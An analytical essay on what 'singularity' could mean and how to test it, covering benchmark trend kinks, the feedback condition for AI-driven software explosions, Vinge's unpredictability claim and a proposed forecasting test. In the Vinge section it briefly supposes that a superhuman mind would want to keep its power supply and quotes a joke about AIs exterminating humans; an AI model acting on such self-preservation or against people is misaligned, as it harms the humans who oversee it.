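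METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra, have a time horizon of about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The update helps because a week is well beyond the old limit, but steady doubling is not a jump or a kink in the trend.

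The new results are weaker for work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from METR's chart. Someone looking for a sudden jump in AI progress can therefore get different answers from benchmarks and everyday work, even when both measure task length.

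### Is a kink enough?

The 2024 kink seems to be the best-supported break in these AI measures. But if a kink of that size were enough for a singularity, there would have been many already, including changes in speed records that nobody calls singularities. AI Impacts reports that the airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year until 1956 and by 129 afterwards. That rate increased eightfold, compared with less than twofold for AI in 2024. Annual gains in the land speed record rose from 1.8 miles an hour to 164 around the time the first jet-propelled cars appeared.

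A kink could matter more if its cause kept speeding up progress, as might happen if AI did more and more of AI research. In that case, the cause would justify the name "singularity", and the kink would only be evidence of that cause.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results can also make the concept empty again. Suppose researchers follow 50 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an impressive jump in a given year. The chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If "singularity" means a jump on any test, almost every year will qualify, and learning that this year qualified gives us only about 0.1 bits of information.

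Sceptics can also misuse the freedom to choose a measure. In September 2026 an enthusiast could cite genuine results from ARC-AGI-3, and a sceptic could cite genuine results from the Epoch index. Neither set of results is much evidence unless the person citing it chose the measure before seeing the results.

### Fixing the jump in advance

A forecaster can avoid this by writing down the measure, the baseline and the size of the jump beforehand. Epoch's September trend line would be a reasonable baseline. It projects a score of 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent range from 166 to 176. A year of progress is about 14 points, so a forecaster who expects a jump of that size could predict that some model will score at least 184 by that date.

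The forecaster would also have to say which edition of the index counts, or how to convert scores between editions. Epoch makes conversion easier by keeping Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the forecast used a single test such as ARC-AGI-3, the forecaster would have to name the harness too, and choose a test on which scores can still rise enough to show a jump. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so no later model can make much of a jump on it with the same harness.

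A sensible test would also require a second measure that relies on different kinds of work. The index and METR's horizons both seemed to speed up in 2024, but both depend heavily on programming, so their agreement could partly come from a shared measurement fault. A jump in both the index and the length of real research tasks AI can complete would be much more convincing.

The hardest part is justifying how large a jump must be to count as sudden. A one-year jump is tiny by AI Impacts' standards, and a ten-year jump may be impossible on Epoch's scale, so the forecaster needs a reason for the threshold that doesn't come from the curve. For example, if a government takes a year to introduce new safety rules, a one-year jump matters because it uses up all the time the government expected to have.

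A definition that requires a sudden jump could still miss the event that people care about. The Industrial Revolution changed Britain without any large jump in output, and AI could transform human affairs just as smoothly. The definition gives the word "singularity" a clear meaning, but someone who expects a gradual transformation could reasonably reject it.

### Jumps under the four questions

1. Which past period fails to qualify? Almost every period does if we look only at AI and require ten years of progress at once. If any technology counts, however, the Eiffel Tower qualifies easily, since AI Impacts puts it about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built. The definition therefore has to say which abilities matter.

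2. What future observation would count against it? A forecast of a jump fails if the measure stays close to its baseline until the deadline. Someone who predicts that AI will improve without jumps would be wrong if a model scored 184 on Epoch's index by January 2027, provided they had agreed beforehand that a year's progress was enough.

3. Did its author fix the measure and the level in advance? AI Impacts set its limits at ten and a hundred years, but it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and used judgment to choose the baselines. Epoch found the April 2024 date by searching for it. For its 2026 report, it decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. ARC Prize had its test and standard harness in place before OpenAI released Astra, but it never set a score that would count as a singularity.

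4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? Once we have chosen a baseline curve, the size of a jump in years is the same on any axis, because the question is when that curve would have reached the new value. Choosing between a linear and an exponential baseline is a different matter, and it was enough to turn Astra from three months early to three weeks late. The 2024 kink is less secure, because Epoch can't tell whether the bend was sharp or took a year, and only a sharp one is sure to survive.

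## AI that speeds up its own development

Some definitions of the singularity specify a cause, AI improving AI, but don't require a jump or a kink in the curve. A perfectly smooth curve could satisfy them.

### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

Good argued in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose the machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 percent better than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

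Chalmers set out a fuller argument in a 2010 paper. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one that is more intelligent than anybody, and "AI++" for one that is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
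4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line has the proviso "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, so his explosion could be quite slow.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Chalmers supports it by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every 10 percent gain makes another 10 percent possible, the 73rd successor is a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. The assumption rules out the series of shrinking gains described above, so anyone who expects the gains to shrink can accept Good's starting point and still reject Chalmers's conclusion.

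In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a milestone he calls the crossover, when a system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. He models the speed of improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of making further progress. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system, so the effort grows as the system gets better. Thorstad (2024) writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

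An AI system's share of the work of developing itself can rise smoothly past the crossover at half, from 49 to 51 percent. That share is hard to measure because contributions to research don't simply add up. If two people carry a piano that neither could lift alone, we can't say which of them did 51 percent of the work. Passing the crossover also doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up, since the difficulty of the research might grow faster than the effort put into it.

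### The feedback condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a small example to show when research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. An AI system on a fixed set of computers writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems need a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. The threshold is four papers, because twice as many systems then have twice as much work and again need two months.

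The general version needs one number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. ("Quality" here means how much research a fixed set of computers can do with the software.) Let *S* be the quality and *E* the total research, both starting at 1. Then S = E^r, or E = S^(1/r). If the software does all the research, the total grows at a rate proportional to the quality, so dE/dt = cS for some constant *c*. Combining the two gives

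(1/S) · dS/dt = rc · S^(1 − 1/r).

The left-hand side is the growth rate of quality. Each doubling of *S* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent more time, and when *r* is 1, growth is exponential.

Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Next four doublings, in days | What the formula gives after a year |
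|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36, 42, 50, 60 | Software about 120 times better |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | Software about 4,600 times better |
| 1.2 | 27, 24, 21, 19 | A pole after 275 days |
| 3 | 19, 12, 8, 5 | A pole after 81 days |

The first row shows why this condition doesn't measure speed. Progress that keeps slowing down could still make software 120 times better in a year if it started fast enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about a similar model, and adds that the feedback can pass its threshold before anyone sees progress speed up.

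The poles in the table depend on assumptions that can't hold forever. The formula keeps *r* and the amount of computing constant, assumes software does all the research, and ignores the duplicated work that comes with a larger workforce. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows, but they see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research.

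Another assumption is that improvement is continuous, but developers may need months to train each new system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that such a delay rules out a pole unless the delay shrinks towards zero. If each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least a day, at most 365 improvements fit into a year, and 365 finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Ord expects growth to be faster than exponential while the cycles get shorter, then to become exponential but still fast, and finally to level off.

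Developers could considerably shorten each cycle of AI improvement. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and developers use part of that gain to cut training time to a third and the remaining tenfold gain to make the system larger. The limited supply of computing for experiments may be harder to overcome. Better software reduces the computing needed for each experiment, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But nobody knows whether small experiments would be enough.

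### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* while people still do most of the research, by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software quality. Eth and Davidson report central estimates, made by Epoch AI, for five kinds of software:

| Software | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
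| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson raise the estimate for current AI to between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out most new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and their scenario holds it fixed. The final range includes 1, so we can't tell from it whether progress would speed up. They still think a software explosion is "at least decently likely" under their assumptions.

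*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return to research, which is the same ratio as *r*, at about 1. In its figures, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year, while research effort triples. But the paper also lists estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort triples in each case, *r* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

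Given this sort of spread, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill sensibly proposed experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 post. They found some evidence that *r* is high enough, but thought the data too weak and the models too doubtful to settle the question. A commenter preferred to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and what stops it, such as its need for so much data.

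*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the size of an explosion using not only *r* but also the initial boost from automation and the distance to the limits of efficiency. It gives a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

### Haven't tools always made better tools?

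If "AI improving AI" means only that tools help make better tools, as lathes did, this definition is as empty as the smooth-curve definition.

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback at all, others growth faster than exponential, and others fully autonomous development, according to METR (2026), a note by two of the economists who wrote the Cunningham paper. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

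Epidemics have the same kind of threshold. An infection can keep spreading from person to person while the number of new cases falls. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, 100 new cases lead to 35 new cases ten rounds later. If each infects 1.1 others, they lead to 259.

Lathes fall below the threshold because a better lathe doesn't produce more engineers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, so it would have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed fixed. An AI system that can do research is different because improving it also adds to the research workforce.

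If Kremer was right about the feedback between population and invention, humanity as a whole is an exception, because it had self-sustaining acceleration for thousands of years. Machines would then be a new part of an old feedback loop. This could still make a great difference, since people can copy a program in minutes but take about twenty years to raise a researcher.

So the definition excludes most of the history of technology without requiring a break in the curve. With *r* at 1.2, software quality rises smoothly from one doubling to the next, and someone could mark the point on the curve where the feedback became strong enough.

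### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to try to check whether AI has reached that point. By their figures, making AI software twice as efficient raises the index by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort to keep growth from slowing, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

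They call the calculation rough, and different assumptions can easily raise or lower the result. They think the self-reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. Using the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey gives only 2 to 4 percent per point. But 9 percent is an average. If the last eight points had brought all the benefit and the first eight none, the recent figure would be 17 percent, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*. If software improves tenfold a year, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and even the average would exceed it.

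The best guess is therefore below the threshold, but the range of uncertainty extends above it. METR also says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

Most of the other evidence also comes from the companies. Anthropic says that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite both figures, which show that the companies rely on AI far more than before but don't measure how much faster AI is improving. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

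Anthropic has a more direct test, which is whether there has been a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. In September 2026 it reported that it hadn't found one. The threshold is useful because progress could clearly fall short of it, but reaching it wouldn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. A tool that doubled the pace of research once and then stopped improving would be enough. Anthropic also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

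The company also keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Like Bostrom's crossover, the index measures who does the work. If Claude led every project and each one took as long as before, the index would reach its maximum even though research had not sped up.

Even if AI does speed up its own development, the speedup might be limited to certain tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could speed up progress on tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, well before it improved at work that requires judgment. Some of those gains are also limited. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The result might be a short period of rapid progress that ends when the easy improvements run out, with little effect on the wider economy.

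### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far exceed that of humans.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research.

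This is good evidence that research gets harder, but the feedback condition already allows for that. Over 43 years, the amount of research needed to keep Moore's law going grew about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in the same period, so *r* is roughly 5. By that estimate, the return on chip research was more than enough to sustain an explosion if chips had been able to do the research, but people had to do the extra work.

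Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that the growth has to be *sustained*. World population also grew faster and faster for a long time before it slowed. A high *r* today is little evidence of what *r* will be after software has become a thousand times better, and advocates of the singularity need it to stay high throughout. He also questions what it means to say that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years. That figure comes from 25 doublings, one every two years, which is a reasonable description of progress in computer chips but an odd one of growth in intelligence.

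Thorstad's position is closer than it looks to the partial defence in *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which claims only that self-improvement could bring rapid changes that matter for safety. If *r* started above 1 and fell well below it after three doublings, software would become eight times better and then improve more slowly. Thorstad would be right that there was no singularity, but people might still have had only a few months to deal with much more capable systems. Ord adds that if AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, a decade of progress would take one year.

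### The feedback definition under the four questions

1. Which past period fails to qualify? If any feedback counts, none does, because people have always used tools to make tools. If AI has to speed up its own progress without more human labour or computing, every past period fails, and on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues the present probably does too. The long feedback between population and invention would qualify if the definition didn't specify machines.

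2. What future observation would count against it? A forecast of an explosion would be wrong if AI systems did practically all AI research and each doubling of software quality still took longer than the last. Companies will probably keep buying more computers, so someone would have to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more hardware. Good's argument has no deadline, and Chalmers's allows centuries. A METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is easier to check. It asked whether the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave it 8 percent.

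3. Did its author fix the measure and the level in advance? Good fixed neither. Bostrom fixed the level at half of the work but not a way to divide up the credit. In the feedback condition, the level of 1 comes from the mathematics, so nobody can move it after seeing the results. The inputs are much less secure, because researchers still have to choose among very different estimates of software progress and rely on companies to report how much AI helps them.

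4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? Cunningham and colleagues point out that stretching the scale of AI capability doesn't affect their condition, because the stretch cancels out when they multiply the steps of the loop together. A pole is less safe. It survives a switch to logarithms, but Ord shows that it doesn't survive every change of measure. If a machine stops making mistakes on a certain day, its average time between mistakes goes to infinity, while its share of correct answers merely reaches 100 percent. A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by measuring software quality as the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

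## Changes in worldview and the limits of prediction

AI that speeds up its own research would change the pace of progress, but Vinge was more interested in what people could foresee. In his view, computing power could grow smoothly even as people lost the ability to predict what would come next.

### Vinge's dates and warning signs

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He chose calendar years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In a 2008 article, *Signs of the Singularity*, he stood by the 2030 limit, provided no catastrophe came first.

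He also tried to imagine what people would see if the singularity *wasn't* coming, which few forecasters do. In 1993 he thought hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. In his 2003 additions to the essay, he said he had missed the strongest objection, that people might never write software good enough to use the hardware. He proposed a half-serious law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware doubled every year, software would then improve by the same fixed amount every year. (Chess programs obey this law if we measure them in Elo points and break it if we measure their odds of winning.)

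In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk, Vinge (2007) called a future without a singularity the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this future, software projects would fail so badly that companies had to abandon them. Buyers would stop wanting faster chips that nobody could use properly, so manufacturers would slow down. He imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040, wandering around asking where the singularity was.

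These signs were specific enough to be useful, and most of them haven't appeared. Processor clock speeds leveled off in the mid-2000s, but mainly because the chips got too hot, and the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing. AI companies are now spending heavily on advanced chips. In 2003 Vinge recommended watching whether engineers could apply biological ideas to massively parallel computers, which is a fair description of today's neural networks.

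But the signs only help us check whether people will manage to build superhuman machines, not whether events would become unpredictable afterwards. Vinge's singularity adds this unpredictability to Good's intelligence explosion.

Vinge also made his deadline less strict by allowing for a slow arrival. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". In 2003 he had allowed for more than a century. In 2008 he added that humanity and its computer networks might together become a superhuman being without leaving explicit evidence. Someone could therefore claim in 2031 that a slow, hidden singularity had started on time. His "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours, would be much easier to notice.

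### How unpredictable would it be?

In 2005 Vinge said that what lies beyond the singularity is "less knowable/predictable than before". Two years later he said it was "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity* quotes him in 2008 as calling the world afterwards "intrinsically unintelligible to the likes of us". The 2005 claim is a matter of degree, so we could try to measure it. The later claims are much stronger and harder to believe.

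In an online discussion of Vinge's idea, Finney (1998) pointed out that ants can predict some of what humans do. We might similarly predict a few things about superhuman minds, even if we couldn't understand most of their thinking. For example, a mind that runs on computers will presumably want to keep its electricity supply.

Vinge made predictions of this kind himself. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his 2007 talk, he thought AIs would be wise enough to keep humans around as a backup. When the host asked how long AIs might be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to spare us, he answered, "About four hours." He was presumably joking about the number, but he repeated the backup argument in his notes for another talk, Vinge (2010). He also wrote there that we know no more than before about life after the singularity.

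In the thread *Singularity*, the organizer of the 1998 discussion eventually complained that Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, because a forecast of superhuman minds by 2030 rules out many possible futures. But every generation has had surprises, so if "unknowable" means only that much would surprise us, we need to say how much.

### Kelly on language and writing

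Kelly thought people could go through such a transition without noticing it. In his Technium essay attacking Kurzweil's curves, he called language "a singularity of sorts, as was writing". He argued that the people who acquired them experienced a continuous change and that only later generations could see a break. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while the "rules of the game" changed.

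To illustrate this, Kelly retold a friend's story about cavemen around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One of them suddenly realizes that they are talking. The others don't know what he means, and one asks whether he has finished with his bone. Esther Dyson, a technology commentator, gave Kelly a more familiar comparison, that we wake up every morning but don't know while dreaming that waking is possible.

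The story doesn't quite support Kelly's argument, because one of the cavemen does notice. Some people noticed later transitions too. In 1492, about forty years after Gutenberg began printing, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote a book defending copying by hand. Colquhoun was astonished by British manufacturing during the Industrial Revolution. A better version of Kelly's claim would be that a few people notice a transition as it happens, but nobody can yet tell whether they are right.

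### The exchange of early 2026

Twenty years later, a reader named Michael persuaded Kelly that his argument about curves had missed something. Michael commented on a post in Kelly's newsletter that the rules can shift suddenly in a phase transition while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, so a phase transition isn't about the rate of change.

A pan of water cooled from 20 °C, one degree at a time, gets slightly colder nineteen times and then freezes. The molecules have no fixed arrangement in the liquid, but in ice they line up in a crystal, which makes some directions different from others. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and Michael thought that something similar could happen when people find new ways to coordinate.

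Kelly agreed. He wrote that the older idea of a singularity was a phase transition, and that people had since conflated it with an intelligence explosion, which is only one way to reach a phase transition. He admitted doing this himself and said it would be better to separate the two. He added that we could have a phase transition "any day now", long before the singularity.

The separation is useful because machines might design better machines inside a few laboratories while society stayed much the same, or society might reorganize itself around machines that never improved themselves. But a physicist can say what changes when water freezes and at what temperature, and neither Kelly nor Michael identifies the equivalents in society. Someone could fill this gap by proposing a threshold we could check, for example by predicting that AI agents will negotiate more than half of all contracts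 between companies by 2035.

Without a detail like that, "any day now" doesn't commit Kelly to much. He set no deadline, and in 2006 he had said that people inside a transition can't perceive it. If both remarks are right, a phase transition could happen tomorrow and nobody would be able to tell.

### Questions that people could not have asked

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a more exact account of a break in understanding in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. They use it to solve puzzles until enough results don't fit, and then some scientists adopt a new paradigm. Kuhn held that the two paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning that no neutral language can express all the claims of both.

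Suppose someone had asked an eighteenth-century follower of Newton how much faster a perfect clock runs in orbit than on the ground. In Newton's physics, the whole universe shares a single time, so two perfect clocks can't disagree. The Newtonian would have thought the question was about faulty clocks. Since Einstein, the question has had an answer, which for GPS satellites is about 38 millionths of a second a day.

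Old questions can also disappear. Aristotle's followers wanted to know what keeps an arrow moving after it has left the bow. In Newton's physics, nothing needs to keep it moving, because a moving object carries on until something slows it down.

On this account, a break in worldview would mean that people afterwards care about questions that nobody could have asked before. A wrong prediction alone would not show such a break. A Londoner in 1890 might have been badly wrong about how many horses the city would have in 1930, but he would have understood the question.

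The standard objection is that we can usually translate between worldviews. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1974 that Kuhn describes the old science in modern language, and his readers follow him without difficulty. The question about clocks takes only a few sentences to explain, and Einstein explained relativity to physicists who had been trained in Newtonian physics.

Kuhn later replied that learning a language isn't the same as translating it. A historian can learn to think like an eighteenth-century chemist without finding a modern equivalent for every old term. This is a reasonable defence of Kuhn, but forecasters only need to learn the new ideas, not translate them. If people can learn them in a year or two, they can start making predictions again, and the break is only temporary.

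Vinge's singularity would be worse than an ordinary change in worldview, because we might not be clever enough to learn the new ideas. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he evidently thought it wouldn't. If we were limited in the same way, having the new ideas explained to us wouldn't help. A sceptic writing for Reactor, a science-fiction magazine, accepts that people may go through paradigm shifts but doubts that the future will ever be as hard for us to understand as Worldcon, a science-fiction convention, would be for a goldfish.

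So far the evidence favours the sceptic. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, mathematicians understood the argument well enough to simplify it. That model wasn't superhuman in general, so the result doesn't refute Vinge. His view would gain more support if computers verified a proof of an important theorem and the best mathematicians still couldn't follow it after years of study.

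### Changes that show only in hindsight

If only later generations can see a transition, nobody today can refute the claim that we are in one. Like Altman's gradual singularity, the claim is consistent with both ordinary and strange weeks.

The claim may still have content, even though nobody can check it yet. Historians in 2126 could look back and find that nothing important changed in the 2020s. But they would need to know what to look for, because almost any century contains something that later writers can call a new level of organization.

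Hindsight isn't always reliable either. Kuhn argues that later generations tend to lose sight of scientific revolutions because textbook writers present earlier scientists as working on the same problems as modern ones, so students see a steady accumulation of facts. Kelly, by contrast, thought that people would see the break only later. We would therefore do better to write down now what we expect than to leave historians to decide whether there was a break.

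### A forecasting test

Vinge's claim that prediction will fail is easier to test than Kelly's, because we can measure how well people predict. A panel of forecasters could answer 300 yes-or-no questions every January, a third of them due in one year, a third in three years and a third in five. The questions would cover science, the economy, politics and daily life, as well as AI. The organizers would publish the rules for writing the questions before the first round and keep to them. Otherwise the questions might get harder, and accuracy would fall even if the world were as predictable as before.

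A common way to score such forecasts is to take the gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and square it. A forecaster who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The panel's average score *B* then needs comparing with *B*₀, the score of someone who knows only how often similar questions came out as "yes" in earlier years:

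skill = 1 − B/B₀.

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. Forecasts that are no better than quoting the past average have a skill of 0.

If a break like Vinge's came in mid-2030, the results would follow a recognizable pattern:

| Questions written in January | Due in one year | Due in three years | Due in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028, normal | 2030, normal | 2032, skill collapses |
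| 2028 | 2029, normal | 2031, skill collapses | 2033, skill collapses |
| 2029 | 2030, normal | 2032, skill collapses | 2034, skill collapses |
| 2030 | 2031, skill collapses | 2033, skill collapses | 2035, skill collapses |

Forecasts for five years ahead are usually worse than forecasts for next year, so a difference in accuracy between the columns means little. A break would make the forecasts in all three columns fail from the same date. The first evidence would arrive in January 2031, when the one-year questions from 2030 and the three-year questions from 2028 fall due together, so the test would not require a century of hindsight.

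A sudden shock can produce the same pattern for a while. The pandemic made January 2020 forecasts of air travel badly wrong for the year ahead, but within a few years such forecasts worked again. The test should therefore require that forecasting skill stay near zero for at least three years in a row in most of the subjects it covers.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts for about twenty years, found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Accuracy that close to chance can't fall much further, so the five-year questions should include things that people can normally predict at that distance, such as a country's population.

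The organizers would also have to decide whether forecasters may use AI. People with good AI advisers might accurately predict events that nobody could predict alone, and Vinge hoped that enhancing human intelligence would help researchers keep up. Running one panel with AI and one without would show how much AI affects accuracy.

Old questions might also stay easy to predict while important changes happened elsewhere. Someone in 1990 could have predicted the sales of fax machines quite well without imagining the web. To detect this, the organizers could take each year's new questions and ask whether a one-page explanation would have made them clear to a reader five years earlier. New words alone wouldn't count as a break, because a page is enough to explain what a website is. A growing number of questions that couldn't be explained in a page would be evidence of the kind of break Kuhn described.

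If forecasting skill on questions due from 2031 to 2033 stayed within its earlier range, that would count against a break by then. Vinge's claim about what superhuman minds do to prediction would be refuted even more clearly if someone built Good's ultraintelligent machine and unaided people went on forecasting about as well as before.

### Why being wrong isn't the same as being unable to predict

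A clock that is always ten minutes slow is wrong all day, but its owner can still catch trains by adding ten minutes. Forecasters can be wrong in the same helpful way. Suppose experts answer 100 questions and consistently underestimate how much will happen:

| Questions | Experts' forecast | Events that happened | Experts' score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 likelier events | 20% | 30 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
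| 50 less likely events | 5% | 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| All 100 | – | 40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

If 40 percent of such questions usually come out as "yes", someone who says 40 percent every time scores 0.24. The experts do worse, at 0.29, even though they knew which events were more likely. A reader who had learned from earlier years to replace the experts' 20 percent with 60 and their 5 percent with 20 would score 0.20, which is better than always saying 40 percent. So the test should use corrected forecasts, with the correction fixed before the results come in.

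The best-known finding on AI forecasts looks like this sort of error. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a real failure, but people can allow for it because the error is in a known direction. Errors that switched erratically between too high and too low would be better evidence that nobody can predict what will happen. Benchmarks are also a narrow subject, so the finding doesn't show how well people forecast elections or house prices.

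The Metaculus estimates that Kurzweil reported for when AI would pass the Turing test moved from 2029 to as early as 2026. By July 2026, the site's date for a related question, the arrival of "weakly general AI", was August 2028. If the two questions are close enough to compare, the expected date moved earlier and then later.

A predicted date can change without forecasting having failed, just as a weather forecast for Saturday should change during the week as new information arrives. If forecasters can already tell which way their estimate will move next, they should have moved it. A steady drift in one direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly, an error people could correct.

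Forecasters also disagree a lot. In July the date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 among its experts, assuming that such a system arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even with one definition, a gap of eighteen years would show only that at least one forecast is wrong, and the other could still be right.

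### Worldview and prediction under the four questions

1. Which past period fails to qualify? For Vinge, all of recorded history does. He used to compare the singularity with the rise of humans among the animals, and in 2010 he added the Cambrian explosion, when many complex forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago. Kelly's version admits language and writing but gives no rule for leaving anything out. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued that the singularity has already happened, to the generation that was born into a world of fire and horses and died in an electronic one. He thought that people today will die in much the same world they were born into, so for him the present is what fails to qualify.

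2. What future observation would count against it? Vinge would have been surprised if superhuman intelligence hadn't arrived by the end of 2030, which is a little over four years away. He died in 2024, so nobody can ask him whether a slow or hidden arrival counts. For his claim about prediction, superhuman machines and steady forecasting skill would be enough to refute it. Kelly named no observation that would count against a transition, and "any day now" doesn't supply one.

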